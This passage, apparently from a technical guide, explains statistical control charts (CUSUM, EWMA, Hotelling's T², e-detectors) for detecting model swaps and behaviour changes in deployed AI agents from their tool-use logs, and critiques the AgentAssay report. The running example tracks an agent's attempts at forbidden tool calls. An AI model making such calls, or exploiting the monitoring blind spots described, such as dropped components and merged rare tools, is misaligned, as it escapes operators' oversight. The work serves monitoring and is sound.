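For the large change, every chart is fast enough for most purposes, and the CUSUMs are faster mainly because they update after each session rather than at midnight. For the smallest change, the Shewhart chart takes three times as long as the EWMA. The CUSUM designed for 6%, though optimal for a change of that size, is even slower, because at a rate of 2.5% or 3% its average change per session is still negative and it reaches the threshold only through a run of bad luck. An operator who has to choose one CUSUM design should base it on the smallest change worth investigating, since the CUSUM designed for 3% takes only about two and a half hours longer to detect a swap to 6% than the one designed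 for 6%.

A CUSUM is also more sensitive to errors in the baseline, because it adds up the error along with the evidence. Suppose the true rate is 2.08% but a four-week baseline estimates it at 2%, one standard error too low. The Shewhart chart would then give a false alarm about every eight months, and the CUSUM designed for 3% would give one about every six months.

Correlation between sessions is a bigger problem because it makes false alarms more frequent. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated its effect on charts designed to average about 29,000 observations between false alarms. A correlation of 0.05 between consecutive observations reduced that average to 18,465 for a CUSUM and 16,957 for a Shewhart chart, and a correlation of 0.2 reduced it to about 7,000 and 6,000. Sessions at the shop could be correlated if a customer whose refund fails starts another session immediately.

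Raising the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. Mousavi and Reynolds instead built the correlation into the likelihood ratio, so that a second bad observation in a row counts for less than the first. At a correlation of 0.2 and equal false-alarm rates, their chart detected a rise from 1% to 2.5% after 510 observations, compared with 626 for the ordinary CUSUM.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a language model has settled on an answer, so that the model can stop reasoning early. Successive reasoning steps are clearly dependent, but the paper cites a result that such charts still detect a shift in the mean under mild conditions. That result doesn't show that the false-alarm guarantee of *e*ʰ still holds. An operator who suspects that sessions are correlated should set the threshold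 by simulation, drawing whole days from the baseline instead of single sessions.

### When the new behaviour is unknown

An operator rarely knows whether the next model will attempt more forbidden calls than the old one or fewer, and a CUSUM designed for increases would not detect a decrease. The usual solution is to run a second CUSUM for decreases. If it is designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a session with a forbidden call subtracts 0.69 and a session without one adds 0.010. Decreases in a rare behaviour are therefore slow to detect, and the chart would need 640 sessions to reach a threshold of 6.5 even if the new model never attempted a forbidden call. Running both charts also roughly doubles the number of false alarms if each would produce them equally often on its own.

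To cover different sizes of increase, the operator can likewise run the CUSUMs for 3% and 6% side by side and act on whichever raises an alarm first. Adding 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to each threshold compensates for having two charts. The mean delay is then at most about 2.9 days for a swap to 3% and 0.33 days for a swap to 6%, so the pair is almost as fast as the better chart in each case. This is probably the best compromise between speed and simplicity for one measure with two or three plausible sizes of change.

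A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart doesn't require the operator to choose a new rate. For each possible starting session, it calculates the rate *p̂* observed since then and the evidence *n* × *D*(*p̂*, *p*₀), where *n* is the number of sessions since the start and *D* is the divergence between the observed and baseline rates. It then takes the largest value over all starting sessions, and the session that gives this value is an estimate of when the swap happened. If 20 of the last 400 sessions contained a forbidden call, the observed rate is 5% and the evidence is 400 × 0.0163 = 6.5. The chart needs a higher threshold than a single CUSUM because choosing the best-fitting rate and date makes chance patterns look more convincing. It also needs more computation, which the operator can limit by considering only recent starting sessions.

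An adaptive CUSUM keeps the simple running sum but re-estimates the new rate as data arrive. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) uses one to monitor the time between events, such as failures of two components on a circuit board. In nearly all the paper's simulations, it clearly outperformed a Shewhart chart that used only the latest event.

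Time between events is a natural measure for rare acts, but it contains no extra information. A daily count that is almost always zero makes a poor chart. Saccucci and colleagues show that a CUSUM of the number of observations between events is equivalent to an ordinary session-by-session CUSUM with a small head start. Some earlier researchers overlooked the head start and concluded that the between-events chart was more sensitive.

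All these methods assume that the operator can specify the probability of each observation under the old behaviour. That is easy for a yes-or-no measure but difficult for cost, because a few sessions may cost hundreds of times more than the rest. Nonparametric charts avoid this assumption by comparing new data directly with the baseline sample, for example by ranks. Nguyen and Wang test each day's data against the baseline and show how to combine the daily p-values into a moving average. Twice the average of the p-values is a valid p-value even if they depend on each other, but the average alone is not.

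The form of the average strongly affects how long the chart takes to detect a swap. Suppose λ is 0.2, past p-values average 0.5 and the alarm limit is 0.25%. Even if every p-value after a swap were zero, the doubled average would take 27 days to fall below the limit, because the old values lose influence slowly. Nguyen and Wang's method also allows averages that give more influence to the smallest p-values, and these react much faster.

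*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies e-detectors, a newer family of charts that offers similar guarantees without requiring a full description of the old behaviour. An e-detector can be understood as a gambler who stakes one more pound at each session on the claim that behaviour has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so after *t* sessions the gambler's expected holdings are at most *t* pounds. The chart raises an alarm when the holdings reach *b* pounds, which makes the mean time to a false alarm at least *b* sessions.

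For the shop, each session could multiply the gambler's existing money by 3 if it contains a forbidden call and by 0.96 if it doesn't. These are the likelihood ratios of the CUSUM for 6%. The bets are fair or worse for the gambler at any pre-swap rate up to 2%, so the operator doesn't need to know that rate exactly. With these bets, the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, an alternative to the CUSUM that adds up the evidence from every starting session instead of keeping only the largest. Its guarantee is much tighter, and at the shop a limit of 10,000 gives a true mean of about 14,000 sessions before a false alarm.

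For a measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of order lookups in a session, the multiplier can be 1 + *c*(*x* − μ), where *x* is the new value, μ the baseline mean and *c* a small positive number. The multiplier averages 1 whenever the true mean is μ, whatever the shape of the distribution. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the gambler can split each pound between bets on 3%, 6% and 10% and keep the same guarantee. This generality usually makes detection somewhat slower than with a CUSUM designed for the exact change that occurs.

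### Delays much longer than the mean

A mean delay can be misleading because some swaps take far longer to detect. A Shewhart chart has the same chance of an alarm every day after a swap. After a swap to 3%, that chance is 25%, so the mean delay is four days, but one swap in 20 goes undetected for more than ten days. After a swap to 2.5%, the mean delay is 21 days, and one swap in 20 goes undetected for two months.

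A CUSUM designed for the right change has a shorter tail of detection delays because it accumulates evidence from earlier days. For a swap to 3%, the slowest 5% of detections take about six days or more, compared with a mean of 2.6 days. An operator who has promised to detect a swap within a week should therefore choose the threshold using the 95th percentile of the delay, which the same simulation provides.

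Times to a false alarm are even more spread out. For most charts they follow a roughly exponential distribution, so about 63% of false alarms come before the mean. A chart with a mean of 410 days could also do much worse, raising a false alarm on the first day half the time and on day 819 otherwise. Ramdas shows that an e-detector can't behave like this, because its chance of a false alarm within *t* sessions is at most *t*/*b*. With *b* set to 410,000 sessions, the chance of a false alarm in the shop's first 30 days is at most 7.3%.

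## Monitoring many measures of tool use together

Charting ten measures separately can give up to ten times as many false alarms as charting one, and none of the charts can detect a change in how the measures vary together. A chart that combines the measures into one statistic avoids both problems, but tool-use data violate several of the assumptions behind the standard versions.

### Two tools that normally rise together

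Suppose the shop's agent averages eight tool calls per session: 3.2 order lookups, 2.8 policy searches and 2.0 other calls. The daily averages for lookups and searches each have a standard deviation of 0.08, and their correlation is 0.8 because complicated questions need more of both. A swap then raises average lookups to 3.32 and lowers average searches to 2.68.

Each average has moved by 1.5 standard deviations, so on a typical day both stay within limits of three standard deviations. Two separate charts would raise an alarm on only about 13% of days. But the combination is very unusual, because lookups and searches rose and fell together with the old model.

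The changes, in standard deviations, are *z*₁ = 1.5 and *z*₂ = −1.5, so they differ by 3. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so a value of 3 is 4.7 standard deviations from normal. If both averages had risen by 1.5 standard deviations, the difference would have been zero.

### Hotelling's T²

The difference works here because the two tools moved in opposite directions. After another swap, the most revealing combination might be a sum, or twice one measure minus another. Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, covers all of them. Let **x** be the day's averages, **μ** the baseline averages and **Σ** their covariance matrix. A combination with weights **a** has a squared score of

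(**a**ᵀ(**x** − **μ**))² / (**a**ᵀ**Σa**).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when **a** is proportional to **Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**). Substituting those weights gives

*T*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**).

T² is therefore the squared score of the day's most unusual weighted combination of measures. For two measures with correlation ρ, it equals (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − ρ²). T² is 22.5 after the swap, but 2.5 on a day when both averages rise by 1.5 standard deviations.

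Choosing the most unusual combination every day also makes chance variation look larger, so the limit must rise with the number of measures, *p*. If the averages are normally distributed and the operator knows the baseline exactly, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. For two measures, a limit of 12.0 gives one false alarm in 410 days, and the chart would detect the example swap on about nine days in ten.

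The operator estimates **μ** and **Σ** from the baseline, preferably with a robust method, and the limit has to allow for error in those estimates. JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025) therefore gives separate limits for the baseline data and for new data. With *m* baseline days and *p* measures, the limit for a new day is *p*(*m* + 1)(*m* − 1)/(*m*(*m* − *p*)) times a critical value of the F distribution with *p* and *m* − *p* degrees of freedom. With a four-week baseline, this raises the limit from 12.0 to 16.5 for two measures and from 27 to about 70 for ten. At a limit of 70, the operator would miss all but the swaps that change behaviour most.

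T² also responds mainly to changes in averages. Chen and colleagues generated a series whose distribution changed shape halfway through while its mean and variance barely moved, and standard charts of the mean and standard deviation raised no alarm. A model swap could have a similar effect if the new model finished half its sessions in fewer steps and the rest in more. Adding a measure such as the share of sessions with more than 20 steps would help detect this.

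### Running versions

A daily T² chart forgets the past, just as a Shewhart chart does. The multivariate EWMA, which Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, introduced, first averages the deviations over time:

**E**ₜ = λ(**x**ₜ − **μ**) + (1 − λ)**E**ₜ₋₁.

It then calculates T² for **E**ₜ, using the covariance matrix of the average, which settles at λ/(2 − λ) times **Σ**. With λ = 0.2 this is a ninth of **Σ**, so a lasting shift eventually contributes nine times as much to this statistic as to the daily T². For example, a swap that added 0.04 lookups and removed 0.04 searches would contribute 2.5 to the daily statistic and eventually 22.5 to the running one.

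Lowry and colleagues found that the chart's run lengths resemble those of multivariate CUSUMs. For normal data, the run lengths depend only on the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of (**μ**₁ − **μ**)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**), where **μ**₁ holds the averages after the swap. Two swaps at the same distance therefore take equally long to detect, whichever measures they affect. Lowry and colleagues also recommend using a daily T² chart alongside either running version. If chance has pushed the running average in one direction just before a swap pushes it in the other, the average first has to return to zero, which delays detection.

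One multivariate CUSUM, for which TIBCO's *Multivariate Quality Control Computational Details* gives the calculation, adds up the deviations since its last reset. If **C**ₜ is that sum and *n*ₜ the number of days in it, the statistic is

max(0, √(**C**ₜᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**C**ₜ) − *kn*ₜ),

and the sum restarts whenever the statistic reaches zero. TIBCO sets *k* to 0.5, which suits a swap at a distance of about 1, and finds the limits by simulation. The smaller swap in the example lies at a distance of 1.58, so the statistic would eventually climb by about 1.1 a day.

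An operator who has already tested the likely replacement model can do better because they know the direction of the change. They can use an ordinary CUSUM to track a single combination of the measures, with weights **Σ**⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**). For normal data, the average evidence per day is half the squared distance, which is 1.25 for the smaller swap. Adding measures that the swap doesn't affect doesn't make this chart less effective, but the chart may miss a swap to a different model.

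### Shares that sum to one

Many operators chart the share of calls to each tool instead of the number. In the shop, the baseline shares are 40% for lookups, 35% for searches and 25% for other calls. They always sum to 100%, so the sum has a variance of zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Rounding can leave the variance tiny instead of zero, in which case the software may not report an error and T² takes huge, meaningless values.

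The simplest remedy is to drop one category. T² is the same whichever category the operator drops, because the remaining shares determine the missing one.

Shares are also awkward to interpret. If the agent doubled its lookups and changed nothing else, the share of searches would fall from 35% to 25%, although the agent searched as often as before. The ratio of searches to other calls would stay at 1.4. Charts for compositional data (data made up of shares of a whole) therefore often use logarithms of ratios. *Effect of Measurement Errors on the Multivariate CUSUM CoDa Control Chart* (2022) describes two forms. The centred log-ratio divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares before taking the logarithm. The results sum to zero, so their covariance matrix is singular too. The isometric log-ratio produces one coordinate fewer than there are shares and avoids the problem. For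 three shares *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, one choice of coordinates is

ln(*y*₁/*y*₂)/√2 and ln(*y*₁*y*₂/*y*₃²)/√6.

Any of the charts above can then use these coordinates. *Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022), for example, applies a multivariate EWMA to compositional data. Log-ratios can't be computed for days when a tool has no calls, because zero has no logarithm.

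A likelihood-ratio chart works directly with the counts and tolerates zeros. If *n*ᵢ is the day's count for tool *i*, *N* the total and *p*ᵢ the baseline share, the statistic is

*G* = 2 Σ *n*ᵢ ln(*n*ᵢ / *Np*ᵢ),

where a count of zero adds nothing. It compares how probable the counts are under the day's own shares and under the baseline shares. If calls are independent, *G* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are tools.

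If the shares of the shop's 8,000 calls move to 42%, 34% and 24%, *G* is 13.4, above the limit of 12.0. But calls within a session are correlated, and with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the operator has to divide *G* by 3.1. That gives 4.3, which is unremarkable for a single day. To monitor the shares continuously, the operator has to guess the new shares, *q*ᵢ, and add Σ *n*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) to a CUSUM for each session. The operator sets the CUSUM's threshold by simulating whole sessions.

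*Agent Drift* (2026) uses a related chi-squared statistic to compare tool frequencies between sliding windows. The statistic is one of 12 components of its Agent Stability Index, which gives tool use a total weight of 25%. Such an index is easy to read, but its preset weights don't account for how the components vary together.

Another approach treats the measures as parallel streams. In *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring*, Muritala, Brown and colleagues (2026) count how many streams lie above their baseline medians and track the count with an EWMA. In simulations with a false alarm about every 370 samples, the chart took 23 to 30 samples to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the proportion above the median. The method assumes independent streams, but tool shares are dependent because one can rise only if others fall. It would better suit an operator with 20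 separate agents on the same endpoint, provided the agents don't share tools that fail together.

### Rare tools

Suppose the agent calls its tool for closing customer accounts once every ten days on average, so the expected daily count is 0.1. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a common approximation to *G*, adds (*n*ᵢ − *Np*ᵢ)²/*Np*ᵢ for each tool. A single call to this tool adds 8.1, and two calls on the same day add 36.1, enough for an alarm even if every other count is normal. Two or more calls fall on the same day by chance about once in 214 days, so ten such tools would cause a false alarm about every three weeks.

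The usual remedy is to merge rare tools into one category until its expected count is at least five. The operator can also keep them separate and set the limit by simulation. But merging can hide a harmful change. If account closures rose tenfold, they would still average one a day, and the merged category's count might barely change. Tools that can do serious damage need an alert on every call or a separate chart of the time between calls.

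### One change among many measures

Adding measures to T² raises the limit even if the new measures never change, which makes a change in a single measure harder to detect. The alternative is a sparse detector, which is designed for changes that affect few measures. The simplest one uses only the day's largest individual score and raises the limit to allow for the number of measures.

The table gives the approximate chance of an alarm per day for uncorrelated measures, with each chart set to one false alarm in 410 days.

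| Change | Number of measures | T² | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure shifts by 3 standard deviations | 10 | 14% | 25% |
| One measure shifts by 3 standard deviations | 40 | 4% | 16% |
| Every measure shifts by 1 standard deviation | 10 | 17% | 4% |
| Every measure shifts by 1 standard deviation | 40 | 74% | 5% |

If one measure shifts by 3 standard deviations, a chart of that measure alone would raise an alarm on 49% of days. A T² chart of 40 measures would take almost a month, on average, to detect the same shift. But T² is far better than separate charts at detecting a slight shift in all 40.

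Swapping in a different model probably changes several measures at once, since nearly all the pairs of models that Badertdinov and Golubev compared differed on at least three of six measures. Some measures can still change much more than others. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the share of actions that edited files hardly changed (15.9% to 16.1%), but the share of test runs using a quiet-output flag rose from 72% to 96%. It therefore makes sense to run a T² chart on five to ten broad measures and a largest-score chart on a longer list of narrow ones, with half the permitted false alarms allotted to each chart.

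When measures are correlated, the largest-score chart should compare each one with the value predicted from the others. In the two-tool example, searches were 1.5 standard deviations low, so with a baseline correlation of 0.8 we would expect lookups to be 1.2 standard deviations low, but they were 1.5 high. Dividing the gap of 2.7 by its standard deviation, √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, gives a score of 4.5.

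### Principal components and their blind spot

Principal component analysis is another way to reduce the number of measures. It replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much each one varies in the baseline, and the operator keeps the first few. This also removes the problem of shares that sum to one, because their sum has no variance, so it comes last and is dropped.

A swap may change the combinations that vary least. In the two-tool example, the first component is the sum of the two scores, which accounts for 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which accounts for the other 10%. An operator who kept only enough components to explain 90% of the variance would chart only the sum, which the swap did not change.

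This result extends beyond the example. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) concludes that, if all the changes it considers are equally likely, the component with the least variance is the most sensitive on average, mainly because of changes that affect only some of the variables. The leading component is more sensitive in some cases, such as when one variance falls and the correlation is not too close to 1. An operator can cover both by using one chart for T² on the leading components and another for the squared size of the remainder.

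The small components lose their advantage if normal behaviour keeps switching between patterns. In the simulations of *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022), a detector that knew only the average of three normal states could still detect some changes in the small components, but with seven states it could detect none. The shop's operator should therefore first adjust for weekends and types of task, as with single measures.

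### The order of calls

Two models can call the same tools equally often but in a different order. Suppose the old model checks the returns policy before issuing each refund, and the new one checks it afterwards. Each tool's call count and share of calls would stay the same.

Counting transitions reveals the change. For each pair of tools, the script counts how often a call to tool *i* is immediately followed by a call to tool *j*. It also treats the start and end of a session as tools, to record which calls come first and last. If *n*ᵢⱼ is the count for the pair, *n*ᵢ the number of transitions out of tool *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the baseline share of those that lead to tool *j*, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

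2 Σ *n*ᵢⱼ ln(*n*ᵢⱼ / *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢⱼ).

The number of categories grows quickly with the number of tools. Ten tools have 100 possible transitions, 90 of them free to vary, and most are rare. The operator can keep separate categories for the dozen or so most common transitions and any that matter for safety, such as a refund without a preceding policy search, and merge the rest.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and found that their action patterns identified the agent behind an unseen session 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Claude 4 was easy to recognise, since 60% of its transitions went from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart, and the most distinctive transition for both was from creating a file to editing it. Some of the accuracy came from the harness, because sessions from the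 Agentless and Moatless harnesses were almost perfectly recognisable.

A swap to a distilled model, a smaller one trained on a larger model's output, may be harder to detect. Oderinwale found that one such model and its teacher were only about half as far apart as other pairs. A baseline of this kind also applies to only one harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified models from fixed coding tasks and built separate references for each of their three harnesses.

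### Finding the measures behind an alarm

A T² alarm does not indicate which measure changed, but the operator can split the statistic into parts. For two measures,

*T*² = *z*₁² + (*z*₂ − ρ*z*₁)²/(1 − ρ²).

The first part, 2.25 in the example, measures how unusual the number of lookups is on its own. The second, 20.25, measures how unusual the number of searches is given the number of lookups. Lookups alone account for a tenth of the total, and the broken relationship between lookups and searches accounts for the rest. Starting with searches gives the same split here, but in general the split depends on the order, and ten measures can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

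A practical shortcut is to calculate two scores for each measure, one for the measure alone and one given all the others. If only the first score is high, the measure has moved with the others in the usual way. This often points to a change in tasks, since harder questions raise several measures together. If only the second is high, as in the example, the measure's relationship with the others has changed. If both are high, that measure is the best guide to which sessions to read first. With 40 measures, about two will exceed two standard deviations by chance, so small scores deserve little attention.

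After an alarm from a running chart, the operator should calculate these scores from the average since the change probably began, because the last day alone may look ordinary. For a chart of tool counts, the separate terms of Pearson's statistic serve the same purpose. In the example with shares of 42%, 34% and 24%, lookups contribute 8.0 of the 13.5 total.

### AgentAssay and its 86% detection rate

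The technical report *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) applies T² to agents to test, without paying for hundreds of runs, whether a new version behaves differently from the old one. A pass/fail test keeps only one bit from each run, whereas *AgentAssay* turns the run's log into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These describe the mix of tools, the length and branching of the run, the output, the types of action, errors and recoveries, and cost.

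The software projects the fingerprints onto enough principal components to explain 95% of their variance. It then compares the averages of the two versions with a two-sample T²:

*T*² = (*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) **d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**d**,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs, **d** is the difference between the averages and **S** the pooled covariance matrix. The projection copes with the shares of action types, which sum to one, but it has the blind spot described above, since a change confined to the last 5% of the variance would go unnoticed.

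Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials for $227, using five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and code generation. Of these, 5,250 only measured how the models behave and how much their behaviour varies. Mean output ranged from 106 tokens per trial for Llama to 561 for Mistral, so the sessions were very short compared with those of deployed agents.

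The headline result comes from a separate experiment that compared testing methods on four of the models, using ten combinations of model and scenario with 25 repetitions of each. Both pass/fail methods had 0% detection power, whether they used 100 runs or stopped early after 22. Adding fingerprints raised the power to 86% with about 20 runs.

The pass/fail test detected 0% because every agent passed every test throughout, so the pass rate never changed. *AgentAssay* describes no deliberate change to a model, prompt or tool that the fingerprints could have detected. Bhardwaj attributes the 86% result to "subtle behavioral shifts" in token counts, response patterns and steps, and writes that experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation.

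The 86% figure is a detection rate only if the agent is known to have changed. If both sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, a test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time, so 86% would be a very high false-alarm rate. *AgentAssay* does not report the fingerprint test's false-alarm rate, which would settle the question. Splitting one agent's runs into random halves, as Badertdinov and Golubev did, would provide it.

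The figures are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, Bhardwaj gives the power of the fingerprint test as 79%, and that of the full system as both 94% and 98%. The full system supposedly achieved this with no new runs, by analysing stored logs. But Bhardwaj explains that stored logs generally can't show whether a new version has regressed, because they may contain no runs of it.

The claim about sample size needs care too. For a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, the stated formula for the number of runs is

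(*d* + 1) × 8.56/Δ² + (*d* + 1)/2,

where *d* is the number of components and Δ the Mahalanobis distance between the versions. For six components and a distance of 1, it gives 64 runs. The proof first derives a different formula, 4(2.93 + √*d*)²/Δ², which gives 116 runs for both versions together, or 58 each. Bhardwaj attributes the smaller figure to a tighter approximation but does not specify whether it covers one version or both.

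A direct check using the noncentral F distribution, which the proof starts from, gives a total of about 76 runs for 90% power. If the 64 runs cover both versions, the power would be only about 82%. If each version gets 64 runs, the total of 128 is more than enough. An operator planning such a test should use the direct calculation and add runs to allow for error in the estimated covariances.

AgentAssay compares batches of runs before a release and does not monitor a live stream. Running its test every day would have the same drawbacks as any repeated two-sample test. Bhardwaj leaves continuous monitoring to future work and names CUSUM as a possible basis. The fingerprint would be easy to adapt to live monitoring. An operator could calculate it for each live session, subtract the values expected for that type of task and feed the daily averages into a multivariate EWMA.

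## Keeping false alarms rare and testing the monitor

Any chart will detect every swap if its limits are tight enough, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. False alarms also take time to investigate, and after enough of them people will stop investigating alarms.

### How false alarms multiply

A common chart has limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) explains that each reading then has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm if the data are normal and independent. A chart read once a day therefore gives a false alarm about every 370 days. Twenty independent charts have a 1 − 0.9973²⁰ = 5.3% chance of at least one false alarm per day, or about one every 19 days.

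More frequent readings have the same effect. The factory in that paper takes 30 groups of measurements an hour, so it takes 370 groups in only 12.3 hours. An operator could wait for two readings in a row outside the limits before raising an alarm, which would very rarely happen by chance if readings are independent. But if a swap moves the average exactly onto a limit, each reading has a 50% chance of crossing it, and the mean delay rises from two readings to six.

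The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for several charts, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts. If the online shop allows one false alarm in 410 days across its daily Shewhart chart and 19 others, the Shewhart chart's limit rises from 34 forbidden-call sessions a day to 39. Its mean delay after a swap that raises the rate of these sessions from 2% to 3% grows from 4 days to 16. The delay grows much less for a CUSUM, because its threshold rises by only ln 20, or 3.0. For the CUSUM designed for 3%, the mean delay grows from 2.6 days to about 4.

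An operator may also want to know which measures have changed, while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no chart with a finite average run length can limit this rate at its first alarm. Such a chart eventually raises an alarm even if nothing has changed, and every change reported then is false, so the rate is 100%.

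They propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time. If the operator accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over a monitoring run expected to last at most 90 days, the permitted error is 0.1/90, or 1/900 per day. With 20 e-detectors (the betting charts described earlier), one that rises alone has to reach 20 × 900 = 18,000 before the operator reports its measure. If five rise together, each needs to reach only 3,600. This lower threshold suits model swaps, which usually change several measures. Identifying the changed measures can still take more evidence than raising a general alarm, so it makes sense to raise the alarm from a combined statistic and identify the measures afterwards.

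### How many alarms are real

If swaps are rare, most alarms can be false even when the chart is good. Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints and found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Suppose a chart catches all of them but also gives one false alarm per 100 days, or 3.65 a year. Then 0.86/(0.86 + 3.65), or about 19%, of its alarms are real. Twenty such charts running independently on the same endpoint would give 73 false alarms a year for the same 0.86 changes, and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

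The figure varies widely between providers. The table applies the same calculation to Chauvin and colleagues' counts for seven of the ten they monitored.

| Provider | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 38% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 34% |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 20% |
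| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 18% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 0% |

Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. Zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, at which about 11% of alarms would be real. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* found a higher rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, at which 40% of alarms would be real. In 23 days, 8 of its 53 endpoints showed a change that lasted at least four days. Both studies' methods can detect changes too small to affect an agent's work, so swaps that matter to an operator are probably rarer.

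Reducing false alarms is the most practical way to raise the share of alarms that are real. At 0.86 changes a year, half of a perfect detector's alarms are real if it gives one false alarm every 424 days, and 80% are real at one every 1,700 days. For the shop's CUSUM designed for 3%, increasing the time between false alarms from 100 days to 1,700 adds ln 17, or 2.8, to the threshold and about 1.3 days to the mean delay, which is acceptable for most agents given the fewer false alarms.

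### Why textbook limits fail on agent data

All these calculations assume that sessions are independent and that the chance of a forbidden call is constant, but real sessions come in clusters. One customer may start five sessions about the same failed refund, a scheduled job may send 50 nearly identical tasks, and a tool failure may affect everyone for ten minutes.

Mousavi and Reynolds found that correlation between neighbouring sessions makes false alarms more frequent, because bad observations tend to arrive together and push a CUSUM's sum up before it has time to fall. If 1% of observations are bad overall and the correlation is 0.2, the chance that a bad observation is followed by another is 20.8%. For a chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 4%, that correlation cuts the average run length before a false alarm from 29,051 observations to 5,108. An agent with 1,000 sessions a day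 would then get a false alarm about every five days instead of every 29.

Bursts cause the most false alarms on charts that update after every session. Suppose the shop's order database fails for ten minutes and 12 of the 40 sessions in that time contain a forbidden call. The CUSUM designed for 6% would climb by 12.0, past its threshold of 8.57, while the daily count would reach only about 31 and stay below its limit. Counting each customer once a day, or capping how far the sum can rise in an hour, makes such alarms rarer but slows detection of large swaps.

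Daily totals also vary more than the binomial distribution allows, a related problem called overdispersion. Suppose the shop's underlying rate varies from day to day around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The usual limit of 3.3% would then give a false alarm about every 100 days instead of every 410. More traffic makes this worse. With 100,000 sessions a day, the binomial formula would put the limit at 2.13%, and about a third of normal days would exceed it.

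The effect can be large. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* estimated that results from 41 hospitals had 4.39 times the expected variance. Several hospitals looked like outliers before correction, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better. One agent's results probably vary less from day to day than results vary between hospitals, but if the shop's daily rates also had 4.39 times the expected variance, a limit at three binomial standard deviations would be only 1.4 true standard deviations from the average, and the chart would give a false alarm about every two weeks.

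A simple correction is Laney's P′ chart, for which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formulas. The operator expresses each day's rate as a number of binomial standard deviations from the average, finds the average absolute difference between consecutive days and divides it by 1.128. The result, σ_z, is about 1 for binomial data and larger for overdispersed data. The limits are

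*p̄* ± 3σ_z√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

where *p̄* is the baseline rate and *n* the day's number of sessions. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a version that also works for averages such as cost per session. They warn that the limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points, and that the chart is unsuitable for strongly autocorrelated data. If bad days come in runs, consecutive days differ little, and the method underestimates the true spread.

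Dependence between days does less harm if each day's test is valid by itself. If each p-value is valid whatever happened on earlier days, Nguyen and Wang's guarantee for charts of daily p-values roughly doubles, to an average run length of at least 1/α for an alarm level of α. The guarantee doesn't apply to a binomial test on overdispersed data, because the p-values are invalid.

### Setting thresholds by replay

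The operator's own logs contain the clusters that the formulas leave out. In replay, the operator uses those logs to build many artificial histories in which the model never changes, then runs the monitor on them to set the thresholds.

1. Set an alarm budget for the whole monitor, such as one false alarm a year.
2. Take the baseline data and remove incidents that ought to raise an alarm, but keep ordinary bursts. Adjust for weekly cycles and types of task exactly as the live monitor does.
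3. Cut the data into blocks of consecutive days, and keep all the sessions and measures of a block together.
4. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a history several years long.
5. Run every chart on this history and record the first alarm. Repeat with 1,000 histories.
6. If the average time to the first alarm is under a year, raise the thresholds. If it is well over a year, lower them. Repeat until it matches the budget.

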